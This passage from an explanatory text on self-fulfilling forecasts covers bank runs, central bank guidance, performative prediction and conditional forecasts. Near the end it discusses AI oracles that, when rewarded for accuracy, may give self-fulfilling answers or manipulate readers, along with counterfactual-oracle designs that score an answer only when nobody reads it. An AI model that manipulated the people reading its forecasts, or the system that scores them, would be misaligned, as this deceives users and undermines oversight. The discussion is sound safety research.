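People do not always follow announcements that point to a worse outcome. Fehr and colleagues describe a game by Beugnot and others in which three players chose to work or to strike, and everyone did best if all three worked. Random announcements of "work" and "strike" failed to coordinate the players, who shifted somewhat towards working whichever was announced. The results of the employment experiment may differ partly because its participants first went through six practice periods in which the experimenters fixed employment to match the announcements.

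Such experiments can show that a mechanism is possible, because the experimenter knows the response function and can rerun the same market many times. They are poor evidence of how often the mechanism operates elsewhere. A bank depositor has other sources of news and much more at stake than a student with an experimental account, and gets no practice runs and rarely 50 periods to learn.

### The depositors' two right answers

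Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983) why calm and a run are both possible at a sound bank. Banks let people withdraw at short notice but invest the money in projects that take time. Suppose 100 people each deposit $100, and the bank invests it all. Each $100 invested is worth $100 if the bank pulls it out after one year and $150 after two. The bank pays $110 to anyone who withdraws after one year and divides the rest among the other depositors after two. Everyone knows that 25 depositors will need their money after one year.

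If only those 25 withdraw, the bank pays out $2,750 and leaves $7,250 invested. This grows to $10,875, or $145 for each of the 75 who waited, which is more than the $110 they would have received by withdrawing early. But if all 100 try to withdraw after the first year, the bank can pay 90 of them in full and one in part, and the last nine get nothing. Anyone who expects this is better off trying to withdraw too. Waiting is the better choice as long as no more than 72 people withdraw early. Those who wait get about $111 each if 72 withdraw, but only about $109 if 73 do.

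The bank's investments are the same in both cases. Diamond and Dybvig suggested that depositors might take their cue from a bad earnings report, a run on another bank, a negative government forecast or even sunspots.

They also showed how to prevent the bad outcome. If the government guarantees that people who wait will receive at least $110, they lose nothing by waiting, so a forecast that everyone will run is no longer self-consistent. In the model this insurance costs nothing, because the run it covers never happens. A bank that is known to stop payments after 25 withdrawals achieves the same result, provided that only 25 people need their money. Both measures change the response function, whereas a reassuring forecast does not and so leaves a run possible.

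### Central banks as forecasters

A central bank that forecasts inflation also sets interest rates, so it can influence both what people expect and how the economy responds. Suppose that workers and firms set wages and prices according to the published inflation forecast, and that inflation would match any forecast if interest rates stayed the same. Every forecast would then be self-consistent. Now suppose the bank commits to raising rates enough to lower inflation by half a point for each point the forecast is above 2 per cent. A forecast of 4 per cent then leads to inflation of 3 per cent. The commitment reduces the slope from 1 to 0.5, which leaves 2 per cent as the only self-consistent forecast.

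Central banks also publish guidance about their own future interest rates, which may be a prediction or a promise. Jeffrey Campbell and colleagues called the predictions Delphic and the promises Odyssean in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (2012). The two can have opposite effects. If a bank announces that rates will probably stay low for two years, a firm that takes this as a forecast of a weak economy may cancel an investment, while one that takes it as a promise of cheap credit may go ahead.

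Some economists proposed that a central bank should base its policy on private forecasts, tightening whenever private forecasters expected inflation above the target. Ben Bernanke, later chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Michael Woodford warned against this in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (1997), because private forecasters will allow for the bank's reaction.

For example, suppose they notice a pressure that would raise inflation from 2 to 3 per cent, and that the central bank cannot see it. The bank watches their forecast F and takes k points off inflation for each point by which F exceeds 2. The self-consistent forecast satisfies F = 3 − k(F − 2), which gives

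F = 2 + 1/(1 + k)

The forecast is 2.5 per cent with k = 1, 2.1 per cent with k = 9, and 2.01 per cent with k = 99. The more strongly the bank reacts, the closer inflation is to the target and the less one can learn about the pressure from the forecast. If forecasters round to one decimal place, a bank with k = 99 sees a forecast of 2.0 and does nothing.

This method cannot succeed completely. If private forecasters always expected inflation of 2 per cent, the bank would never see a reason to tighten, and inflation would be 3 per cent. Bernanke and Woodford proved that when a central bank strictly targets private forecasts, there is typically no self-consistent forecast. They also found that looser rules based on forecasts are especially likely to allow several. They concluded that central banks can learn from private forecasts but must base policy on their own model of the economy.

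### Whether a forecaster should choose the better outcome

The newspaper that covers the bank has no such powers. It can only choose a number, and it cannot use accuracy to decide between 10, 60 and 90 per cent. A scoring rule may still favour some of these forecasts over others. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.09 at 10 and 90 per cent and 0.24 at 60. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that any proper score for a yes-or-no question will favour either the highest or the lowest self-consistent forecast. This follows from the score's formula, which takes no account of what a run would do to depositors.

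The forecaster therefore partly chooses the outcome by choosing the forecast, and there is a strong case for publishing 10 per cent. It is as honest as 90 per cent, since either forecast would prove correct if published, and it spares many people a loss. Patomäki goes further and argues that the main aim of social science is to bring about desirable outcomes, and that accurate prediction is a lesser aim. Publishing nothing also affects the outcome, because depositors will then follow some other cue, perhaps a rumour. In the employment experiment, an announcer who forecast high employment in every period might have been right nearly every time while making everyone richer.

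The first argument against choosing the calm outcome is that the forecaster may be wrong to think it is possible. Publishing 10 per cent is honest only if 10 per cent is self-consistent. If the bank is insolvent, or the rumours have already spread too far, there may be no calm outcome to choose, and the people who believed the forecast will be last in the queue to withdraw their money. A forecaster who wants good news to be true is badly placed to judge whether a calm outcome is possible.

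Readers may also stop believing a forecaster who picks the better outcome. In principle, if a newspaper always published the lowest self-consistent figure, readers could still infer from a forecast of 10 per cent that a calm outcome was possible. But they cannot see whether the newspaper calculated that figure or merely hoped for it. Once they suspect it was only a hope, they respond less to the forecast, and the response function that made 10 per cent correct no longer applies.

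People may also disagree about which outcome is better. In Duffy and Fisher's market, some traders did better at the high price and others at the low one, just as homeowners benefit from high house prices and buyers from low ones. Although Patomäki emphasizes desirable outcomes, he warns that people can adjust their public forecasts to suit their own interests or values. A central bank has a legal mandate to keep inflation near a target, but nobody has given a newspaper or a forecasting company the authority to set house prices.

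Oesterheld and colleagues would ideally have a powerful AI forecaster ignore how it might influence the world. They describe training methods in which the forecaster treats the outcome as fixed while it improves its forecast, then repeats the process with the new outcome. Such a forecaster has no incentive to favour one self-consistent forecast over another, but its starting point still affects which one it reaches. In the bank example, it ends near 10 per cent if it starts at 55, and near 90 if it starts at 65, so whoever sets the first forecast may unknowingly determine what happens to the bank.

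A forecaster who can see several self-consistent forecasts could publish all of them and leave the choice to people with the authority and means to act, such as a deposit insurer. This is more open than picking one without saying so, but the full set is a new message with its own response function. Depositors who read that the chance of a run is 10 per cent if everyone stays calm and 90 per cent if they don't may withdraw their money before others do.

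## Updating a forecasting model on data its own forecasts have shaped

The newspaper that published last year's share of bank runs as this year's forecast was retraining a very simple model. Lenders, hospitals and websites refit larger models to recent data when the predictions stop matching events. If people have changed their behaviour because of the old model, the new one learns from data that the old one helped to produce, and its own predictions then change the data again. In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt proposed a framework for working out where this process leads.

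### From a model to the data it brings about

A response function maps one forecast to one outcome. A lender's model makes a separate prediction for each applicant, so the framework uses a *distribution map*, D(θ), where θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. D(θ) is the distribution of the data after the lender starts using the model. The data include facts about people as well as outcomes, so the map covers both an applicant who changes payment habits to look safer and one who defaults because an unfavorable prediction raised the interest rate.

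A model's risk is its average loss on a set of data, such as its mean squared error. The *performative risk* of a model θ is its risk on D(θ), the data that the model itself brings about.

"The best model" can then mean two things. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that its deployment has produced. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower performative risk, with each model judged on the data that its own deployment would produce. A company can check stability by fitting a new model to current data and seeing whether it does better than the deployed one. Checking optimality is much harder, because current data generally don't show what would happen if the company deployed a different model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, in which nothing we hear challenges what we believe.

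The basic framework assumes that a given model always leads to the same data, whatever models came before it, and that people have finished reacting to the model by the time the data is collected. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, traffic may settle within hours of a change in a navigation app, but loan applicants may take years to learn how a new model treats them.

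### Two retraining sequences

Suppose a company publishes one forecast each year for the average rise in house prices across many towns. It retrains by setting its forecast to the previous year's average rise, which is the number with the lowest squared error on that year's data. Without a forecast, prices would rise by 10 per cent. Each percentage point in the forecast adds half a point, because buyers hurry to buy before prices go up, so the average rise is 10 + 0.5 × forecast.

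The company first forecasts that prices will rise by 10 per cent, and they rise by 15. It retrains the model and forecasts 15, and they rise by 17.5. Each retraining halves the forecast's remaining distance from 20 per cent. A forecast of 20 is stable because prices then rise by 20 per cent on average, so retraining leaves the forecast unchanged.

Now suppose the model forecasts the change in the wheat price, and growers plant more when they expect a rise. The average outcome is 10 − 1.2 × forecast. A forecast of 10 per cent leads to a fall of 2 per cent, a forecast of −2 leads to a rise of 12.4, and a forecast of 12.4 leads to a fall of 4.9. The stable forecast is about 4.5 per cent, but each retraining moves the forecast to the other side of that value and 1.2 times as far from it.

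### When retraining converges

These results follow the slope rule for single forecasts. The founders of the framework proved a version for models with many parameters. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters of two models differ by one unit, the data they bring about differ by at most ε. The distance between two sets of data is the least average distance by which someone would have to move the data points to turn one set into the other.
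- γ measures the strong convexity of the loss, which is how sharply it curves upwards, at the least, as the parameters move away from their best values.
- β measures the smoothness of the loss, which is how much its slope with respect to the parameters can change when a data point moves by one unit.

The proof follows a change in the model through one round of retraining. If the parameters change by one unit, the data move by at most ε. This changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is below 1, every round brings the model closer to the stable one, and after k rounds the remaining distance is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the initial distance.

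Half the squared error is (θ − z)²/2, where z is the outcome, and its slope with respect to θ is θ − z. The slope changes by one when either θ or z changes by one, so γ and β are both 1 and the condition is ε < 1. The house-price example has a sensitivity of 0.5 and meets the condition, while the wheat example has a sensitivity of 1.2 and does not.

Smaller steps can prevent overshooting here too, as they did for the pollster. One method keeps steps small by adding a term to the loss that penalizes large changes from one model to the next. Slow reactions to the forecasts can have the same effect. If only half the wheat market responds to the new forecast each year and the other half repeats last year's price change, full retraining gives forecasts of 10, 4, 4.6 and 4.54.

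Sensitivity has no finite value if a small change in the prediction causes a jump in the data. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, use the example of models that predict which patients will return to hospital soon after discharge. Suppose a group has a 30 per cent chance of returning, and the hospital follows up every patient whose predicted risk is above 20 per cent, which cuts the chance to 10 per cent. Only 10 per cent of the group return in the new data, so the retrained model predicts a low risk. The hospital then stops the follow-up, 30 per cent return, and the next model flags the group again. The predictions alternate between 30 and 10 per cent indefinitely, and the group goes without the follow-up it needs half the time.

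How often to deploy a model is a separate decision from how often to update it. In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues point out that updating a model's parameters affects the data only once the updated model is deployed. A company can release a new version after every data point ("greedy" deployment) or collect many data points before each release ("lazy" deployment). Both converge under conditions like the one above. Greedy deployment works well when people respond weakly to the forecasts. Lazy deployment converges faster when they respond strongly, and needs fewer releases but more data.

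### A stable model can be the worst one

Retraining can converge to the worst available model. Suppose a website predicts the chance p that a visitor will watch a certain video, and displays the video more prominently the higher p is. The actual chance is 0.05 + 0.9p. The sensitivity is 0.9, so retraining converges. Starting at 0.9, the prediction moves to 0.86, then 0.824, and eventually approaches 0.5, the only stable prediction.

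The expected squared error after deployment is 0.122 for a prediction of 0.9 and 0.146 for 0.86, and it peaks at 0.25 for 0.5. Each retraining improved the fit to the website's existing data but made the next deployment less accurate. Predictions of 0 and 1 have an error of only 0.05, because nearly everyone ignores the video after a prediction of 0 and watches it after a prediction of 1. Ordinary retraining is enough here to cause the same weakness that Perdomo's calibrated forecasts had.

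The optimal predictions are not stable either. Five per cent of visitors still watch if the website predicts 0, so a new model fitted to those data would predict 0.05. Retraining would then move the predictions back towards 0.5.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of reducing performative risk. *Learning* means fitting current data better, and *steering* means moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. When the website changes its prediction from 0.5 to 0, its error on the old data doubles to 0.5, since half of those visitors watched. Once the video has dropped out of sight, the error falls to 0.05, so the whole gain comes from steering. A small site whose visitors find the same videos elsewhere could not steer them this way and could only learn. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this difference to the one between a firm that must accept the market price and a firm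 that can set it.

"Optimal" thus refers only to the forecaster's own loss. A website can lower its loss by hiding a video to make its audience predictable, but this doesn't benefit people who would have enjoyed the video.

Stable and optimal models are close together when people respond weakly to forecasts. Under the framework's assumptions, their parameters differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. With half the squared error and outcomes between 0 and 1, L and γ are both 1, so at a sensitivity of 0.05 the two predictions differ by at most 0.1. At the video's sensitivity of 0.9 the limit is 1.8, which is uninformative because predictions between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. A company can therefore simply retrain if it knows the response is weak, but otherwise it has to measure the response.

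### Searching for the optimum

The most direct way to look for an optimal model is to deploy slightly different models, compare their losses after people have reacted, and move in the direction that lowers the loss. This requires no theory of how people react, but it takes many deployments and can stop at a model that is better than similar models but not the best overall. In the video example, a search that starts at 0.4 ends at 0, and one that starts at 0.6 ends at 1. Those two endpoints happen to be equally good, but the search might still end at one of them if it were much worse than the other.

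Such a search is safe if performative risk is convex, meaning that its graph is shaped like a bowl. The loss can be convex even when the performative risk is not. In the video example, the loss is squared error, which is convex, but the performative risk is an upside-down bowl with its peak at 0.5. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives conditions that guarantee convex performative risk. These conditions can be met when the model shifts or stretches the data in proportion to its parameters, as it does in the wheat example. The performative risk there is (10 − 2.2θ)² plus a constant for the random variation between markets, and it is lowest when θ is about 4.5. Minimising this formula directly gives the forecast that plain retraining kept overshooting.

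The forecaster must estimate the response before using the formula. The usual method is to deploy several models, fit an equation to the resulting data, and minimise the performative risk that the equation implies. The website could try predictions of 0.3 and 0.7, see 32 and 68 per cent of visitors watch, draw a straight line through the two points and conclude that a prediction of 0 would have an error of 0.05. But suppose fans search for the video when the site hides it, so that 30 per cent of visitors still watch at a prediction of 0. The error is then 0.3, worse than the 0.25 at the stable prediction. More data at 0.3 and 0.7 would not reveal that the line is wrong near 0. An imperfect equation may still be the best choice when data are scarce, because methods that assume less need far more data.

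One of those methods, by Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues, makes better use of each deployment. After deploying one model, a company can calculate how any other model would have done on the same data. It doesn't know how the data would have shifted under the other model, but if it knows the sensitivity, it can calculate the most difference the shift could make. Some models do so badly that no possible shift could make them the best, and the company can rule them out without deploying them. But the guarantee improves slowly. For a problem with ten effective dimensions, halving the guaranteed average excess loss can take about 4,000 times as many deployments.

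Finding the optimal model is easier if predictions change people's outcomes but not other facts about them, and if each person's outcome depends only on the prediction for that person. Once the forecaster has used past predictions to estimate how outcomes respond, the optimal model is the one that chooses, for each person, the prediction with the lowest expected loss.

Suppose a pupil has a 60 per cent chance of graduating without help and an 80 per cent chance with it, and the school helps everyone whom the model predicts will drop out. Predicting that the pupil will graduate is wrong 40 per cent of the time, while predicting that the pupil will drop out brings help and is wrong 80 per cent of the time. If the loss counts wrong predictions, the optimal model therefore predicts that the pupil will graduate, and the pupil gets no help. A loss that counts dropouts favours predicting that the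 pupil will drop out, because that prediction brings help. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a forecaster who has learned well enough how outcomes respond to predictions can change the loss later without relearning that response, although the school must still choose which loss to use.

### When the sample and the population react differently

Most of this theory assumes the data cover everyone, but an organisation often tests a model on a few people before using it on many. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines what the organisation can conclude from such a test. In one example, a navigation app tests new route predictions on drivers in San Francisco before releasing them to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the test drivers behave as the app predicts and everyone else does the opposite, so the app looks most accurate in the test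 just before it fails in wider use.

Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how much worse a model can do in the population than in the sample. The part of the limit due to sampling error shrinks as the sample grows. The part due to reactions to the forecasts depends on the share of the sample that reacts, so a larger sample doesn't remove it unless that share also falls.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate this with German employment records. Job centres might predict who will stay unemployed and offer those people training, which would make the prediction less likely to come true. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had a change in at least one recorded characteristic within 14 days. They use this to calculate, with 95 per cent confidence, that a retrained model's loss in the population would exceed its loss in the sample by at most 0.3. Sampling error accounts for 0.01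 of this and reactions to the predictions for 0.29. The loss is logarithmic, so a forecaster who gave everyone a 50 per cent chance would have a loss of 0.69. A model with a loss of 0.4 in the sample could therefore have a loss of 0.7 in the population, which is no better than giving everyone a 50 per cent chance.

The guarantee is very loose at a reaction rate of 3 per cent, largely because the method assumes little about how people react. The figure of 1,816 is also only a stand-in. A real application would need records of past predictions, which are rarely available, and people's records can change for many other reasons in the two weeks after they lose a job. Rodemann and colleagues call the exercise an illustration.

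In a second exercise, they simulated training programmes for between 1 and 50 per cent of 41,585 job seekers, assuming that everyone trained found work. The guarantee weakened as the programme trained more people. Rodemann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. The calculation supports a narrower claim, because it showed an increase in the limit on the worst-case error, not in measured error. Changing people's circumstances can also be informative, since a job centre that trained nobody would never find out how well training works.

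Rodemann and colleagues advise applying the original model to the population and using the later rounds of data to estimate how many people will react. Their advice differs from the case for repeated retraining because the two start from different situations. The convergence theorem assumes that each new model is trained on data from the population it will serve. Rodemann and colleagues consider an organisation that keeps retraining on one test group, whose reactions may be nothing like everyone else's. If the test drivers in San Francisco react much as other drivers do, retraining on their data may still improve the app, though the worst-case guarantee will not reflect the improvement.

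### Evidence from outside simulations

Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded a distribution map by deploying a series of models and collecting the data that followed each one. Such a study would cover only the models deployed, might take years, and could be unethical if some of those models harmed people. Most experiments instead start from real data, such as loan records, and add an invented rule for how people react. They can show that an algorithm works if people follow the rule, but not whether people do. Fybish and Susnjak reviewed 84 works and found that many of the proposed algorithms had been demonstrated only on theoretical models or synthetic data.

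The main exception is research on predictions that change outcomes but not people's features. The Wisconsin study of dropout warnings is an example, but it did not test whether repeated retraining would converge or whether searching for the optimum would work better. The theorems reliably describe what follows from a given response to forecasts, but there is little evidence about which responses are common, so a company that relies on retraining has to check whether its own models are converging.

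One safeguard is a hold-out group, whose treatment doesn't depend on the model. In the readmission example, the hospital could give usual care, without follow-up, to a random tenth of the patients it flags. About 30 per cent of them would return, so a model retrained on this group would keep predicting a high risk and the alternation would stop. But if the hospital flags 1,000 people and holds out 100, about 20 of those 100 will be readmitted who would have stayed well with a follow-up.

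## Asking a question whose answer the forecast cannot change

A hospital's hold-out group shows what happens to patients when nobody acts on a prediction. A forecaster can apply the same idea by asking a question whose answer the published forecast cannot change. The wheat economist, for instance, could forecast the chance of a slump for each amount of land that growers might plant. The economist could also wait to publish until they have planted, seal the forecast until after the harvest, or publish the chance of a slump if there were no forecast, which was 80 per cent in the earlier example. Each method avoids the problem of reactions, but is less useful to growers than an ordinary forecast that stayed right after they reacted to it.

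### One forecast for each response

A conditional forecast gives the outcome for each value of some other event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with an epidemic. Officials read a forecast of the probability of many Covid-19 cases. If it is above one half, they order social distancing and there are few cases. Otherwise they do nothing and there are many. Every forecast is wrong, because the probability becomes 0 if the forecast is above one half and 1 if it is not. The response curve jumps down across the diagonal, so no single forecast is self-consistent.

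Now suppose the forecaster publishes two numbers, a 100 per cent chance of many cases without distancing and a zero chance with it. Officials order distancing because it has the lower number, and few cases follow. The other number is right too, since there would have been many cases without distancing. Officials react to the forecast as strongly as before, but their reaction only determines which number applies.

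### What the causal graph must look like

Boeken and colleagues call the target of a conditional forecast *forecast-invariant* if the distribution of the outcome, given the condition, is the same whatever the forecaster publishes. Whether this holds depends on the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In the epidemic example the graph is

forecast → distancing → cases

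The condition has to *d-separate* the forecast from the outcome, which means blocking every path between them, whichever way the arrows point. Conditioning on a variable blocks a path if the variable is a common cause or a link in a chain, as distancing is here. If two arrows on the path point into the variable, the path is already blocked, and conditioning on the variable or one of its effects opens it. So all of the forecast's influence on the outcome must pass through the condition, and the condition and the outcome must not share a hidden cause.

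Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only the graph, a correct conditional forecast is certain to exist exactly when the condition d-separates the forecast from the outcome. Without d-separation, some system with the same graph has no correct forecast, but the system being forecast may still have one. For example, the wheat forecast of 50 per cent was correct even though it had no conditions.

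The condition can consist of several variables. If a forecast affects an epidemic through distancing, masks and vaccination, the forecaster has to condition on all three, and so make eight forecasts if each has two options. The forecast may also depend on facts such as the current infection rate, if the forecaster conditions on those too. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice.

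### Influence by a second route

People who read about a coming wave of infections may stay at home without waiting for an order. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) found in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* that consumer traffic in the United States fell by 60 percentage points early in the pandemic, and that legal restrictions explained only 7 of them. Traffic began to fall before the orders and was closely tied to the number of deaths in each county. This is good evidence that private caution can matter much more than official orders, though it does not show how much of the caution came from forecasts.

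Suppose that without an order, the chance of a large wave is 90 per cent if people have heard no forecast, and that it falls by half a percentage point for each point in the published no-order forecast. Publishing 90 per cent then lowers the chance to 45 per cent. The forecaster could add people's own caution to the condition, if there is a way to measure it. Otherwise the forecaster has to find a no-order forecast that will still be correct after it is published, which is the calculation that conditioning was supposed to avoid. Here that forecast is 60 per cent, because 90 − 0.5 × 60 = 60.

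### A condition that is a sign of hidden trouble

Officials may also know something the forecaster does not. Suppose half of all outbreaks are severe and half are mild. Distancing halves the chance of a large wave, from 80 to 40 per cent in a severe outbreak and from 20 to 10 per cent in a mild one. Using confidential hospital reports, officials order distancing in 90 per cent of severe outbreaks and 10 per cent of mild ones. A large wave then follows 37 per cent of outbreaks with distancing and 26 per cent of those without it, because most orders come in severe outbreaks.

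A forecaster who publishes 37 and 26 per cent has described the record accurately, but those numbers hold only as long as officials go on deciding as before. If officials conclude that distancing does harm and stop ordering it, they will get a large wave in 50 per cent of outbreaks, compared with 25 per cent if they ordered it every time.

In the graph, the forecast and the severity of the outbreak both have arrows into distancing, and severity also affects the number of cases. Conditioning on distancing therefore opens a path from the forecast to cases through severity. Conditioning on severity as well would block that path, if the forecaster could see the hospital reports. The forecaster could also ask what would happen if officials imposed distancing regardless of severity, which gives the useful figures of 25 and 50 per cent. A randomised trial could supply those figures, but the ordinary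 record of distancing orders and outbreak waves could not.

### Branches that never happen

Boeken and colleagues separate two ways in which a conditional forecast can be right. It is observationally correct if it is right for every condition that can occur after publication, and counterfactually correct if it is right for those that cannot. In their epidemic, officials always order distancing, so nobody can check the forecast for the other branch. A forecaster who put the chance of many cases without distancing at 30 per cent, instead of 100, would have the same perfect record. The error would matter to anyone who later asked whether the distancing had been worth its cost. (It also complicates scoring when the forecasts guide the decision, because a forecaster can steer people away from a branch that would expose a mistake.)

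Climate scientists partly avoid this problem by projecting the warming that would follow from a particular path of emissions. These projections come close to meeting the requirement on the causal graph, because publishing one can hardly affect the temperature except through people's emissions and land use, which the projection takes as given.

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections, the earliest from 1970, with the temperatures that followed. Ten were consistent with the observed warming. But eight of the 17 had assumed forcing (the extra heating from greenhouse gases and other influences) that was significantly stronger or weaker than what occurred. The researchers therefore also compared warming per unit of forcing, and by that measure 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations.

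This second comparison can test a projection even if the forcing it assumed never occurred, because warming is roughly proportional to forcing as long as forcing changes slowly. It works badly when the assumed forcing path is very different from the real one, as in a 1988 scenario with roughly constant forcing after 2000. The comparison also showed that several models from the 1970s projected temperatures about right partly by luck. Their warming per unit of forcing was at the high end of the plausible range, which compensated for leaving out every influence except carbon dioxide.

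### Which branch will happen?

Conditional projections leave this question open. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) designed the scenarios for the next generation of climate models. They gave the scenarios no probabilities, because these would depend on judgements that researchers do not widely share. They also assumed that climate change does no damage to the societies producing the emissions. This assumption affects how plausible the scenarios are, especially the hottest ones, but not how much warming follows from given emissions.

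Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, calculates that the seven new scenarios lead to between 1.6 and 3.3°C of warming by 2100, compared with 1.5 to 4.7°C for the previous set. Van Vuuren and colleagues now consider the old top scenario implausible because of climate policy, recent emissions trends and the falling cost of renewable energy. Hausfather attributes only about 0.7°C of the roughly 1.7°C gap between the old top scenario and the path under current policies to real progress in cutting emissions. The rest of the gap exists because the old scenario was never particularly likely. Even the 0.7°C has causes other than climate warnings, such as cheap solar power, so the change should not be read as a large self-defeating forecast.

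A town planning a sea wall to last until 2100 needs some idea of how likely each scenario is. If it considers current policies (2.9°C) and a rollback (3.3°C) equally likely, it might plan for 3.1°C. But these probabilities depend partly on how voters and governments react to the projections, so anyone who combines the scenarios into a single forecast has to allow for reactions again.

### Pandemic scenarios

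Conditions are harder to specify for an epidemic. Between February 2021 and November 2022, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which combined the work of several modelling teams, released 14 rounds of projections. Each round had four scenarios, which varied factors such as vaccination, distancing measures and new variants. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) found that unanticipated variants made seven of the 14 rounds outdated, on average 22 weeks into the projection.

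The researchers could check the projections only under scenarios close to what happened. They excluded the weeks after an unexpected variant became dominant and, for the remaining weeks, kept the scenarios that best matched the actual vaccination rates and variants. This left 292 weeks, and 31 per cent of all the combinations of scenario and week. For these, the hub's 95 per cent intervals for weekly cases contained the actual number 79 per cent of the time. The hub was overconfident, but much less so than the typical individual model, whose intervals contained the actual number only 40 per cent of the time.

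A sound model's projections should be most accurate under the scenario closest to reality. Projections under the plausible scenarios did best in only 57 per cent of comparisons, so in the others a projection may have been right for the wrong reasons. In three rounds with scenarios for distancing and similar measures, the researchers lacked the data to assess those assumptions, so in practice they could not check the condition in the simple epidemic example.

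Two rounds of the hub's projections missed the timing and size of the Delta wave, although their assumptions about how easily the variant spread were reasonable. Howerton and colleagues suggest several causes, including that people changed their behaviour when cases were low in early summer. They were reacting to case numbers, not necessarily to a projection, but a reassuring projection could have the same effect.

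### Short horizons and sealed forecasts

The hub's projections had an error score 48 per cent higher for cases than ordinary forecasts made four weeks ahead, and about twice as high for deaths. This comparison is not a fair test of conditioning, because the four-week forecasts could use more recent data for most of the period.

A short horizon can make conditions unnecessary if the outcome arrives before people can change it. Most of the people who will enter hospital with Covid-19 in the next few days have already caught it, so today's forecast can hardly alter their number. How short the horizon must be depends on how fast people can react. A forecast of the wheat harvest is fairly safe for months once growers have planted, but drivers' reactions may make a traffic forecast wrong within the hour. The drawback of a short horizon is that the warning comes too late for prevention, though a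 hospital can still use it to call in more staff.

Keeping a forecast secret stops it from changing the outcome, however far ahead the forecast is made. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009) announced in November and December 2009 that they had found four bubbles in financial markets, but did not say where. They published only a digital fingerprint of each forecast, a string of characters computed from its text, which would no longer match if anyone changed the text. They withheld the documents until 3 May 2010 to avoid speculation and legal liability, and the fingerprints showed that they had not rewritten their forecasts.

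Two of the four forecasts did well. Brazilian shares and gold changed course within the predicted period. A bond index had changed course just before its forecast came out, and cotton had not clearly done so by the end. Sornette and colleagues had not defined success precisely in advance, so it is hard to judge how good two out of four is.

Nobody can act on a sealed forecast, and a good record with sealed forecasts may not carry over to public ones. The wheat economist's forecast of 80 per cent, for example, is perfectly calibrated only while it stays sealed.

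### An oracle scored only when nobody reads its answer

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed hiding a few forecasts and publishing the rest. They use "oracle" to mean an AI system that can only answer questions. A capable oracle rewarded for accuracy may give self-fulfilling answers or manipulate readers in some other way.

A *counterfactual oracle* can earn a reward only in an "erasure", a rare event in which nobody sees its answer. An automatic system then records the answer, waits for the outcome and scores the oracle. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down with no reward before anyone reads its answer. It therefore does best by reporting the outcome it expects if an erasure occurs. Since nobody reads the answer in an erasure, the answer cannot affect the outcome being scored, which is what proper scoring rules assume.

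Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the answer stayed hidden, the companies earned between 0 and 25. When people read the answer, a company earned 0.7 times what it would have earned with the answer hidden, plus 0.6 times the prediction. The network's error fell to zero for hidden answers but not for published ones. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody read the answer, the trained network predicts 6. If people read that prediction, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The self-consistent prediction, which would match the profit after people read it, is 10.5, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An investor who wants to know the actual profit needs the response function to correct the oracle's answer.

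When the forecast is a warning, though, people may need to know what would happen if nobody reacted to it. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) notes that when we ask an oracle about future risks, we want its predictions to be self-defeating.

Training takes many questions, because the oracle learns only from erasures. If the designers hide one answer in a hundred, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to get a thousand training examples, and users never see those thousand answers. The questions must be precise enough for an automatic system to check the answers, and the oracle must have no way to manipulate that system. After an erasure, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question, since the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. The problem of the branch that never happens also recurs here, because the oracle cannot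 learn whether an untried medical treatment works unless doctors test the treatment during erasures, when nobody has seen the oracle's advice.

In Holtman's variant, erasures occur only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so people can read every real answer. But then there are no real unread cases to check the answers against.

Neither design stops people from reacting to what they read. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes an oracle that tells a defender enough to sabotage the attacker first, which reverses their roles. A counterfactual oracle has no incentive to cause this reversal, but its advice still could.

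Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose best answer stays the same once people know it, if people will read every answer. "Who will win?" was such a question in the earlier election with a mild bandwagon effect, but not in the one with a strong underdog effect, where publishing the private forecast made the leading candidate lose.

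## Why rewarding accuracy can reward a false report

Armstrong and O'Rorke's oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, but most forecasters are scored on forecasts that people have read and perhaps acted on. A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, gives an honest report the best expected score as long as the report cannot affect the event. If it can, the same rule usually gives a better expected score to a number the forecaster knows to be wrong.

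If the event has probability q and the forecaster reports p, the expected Brier score (lower is better) is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

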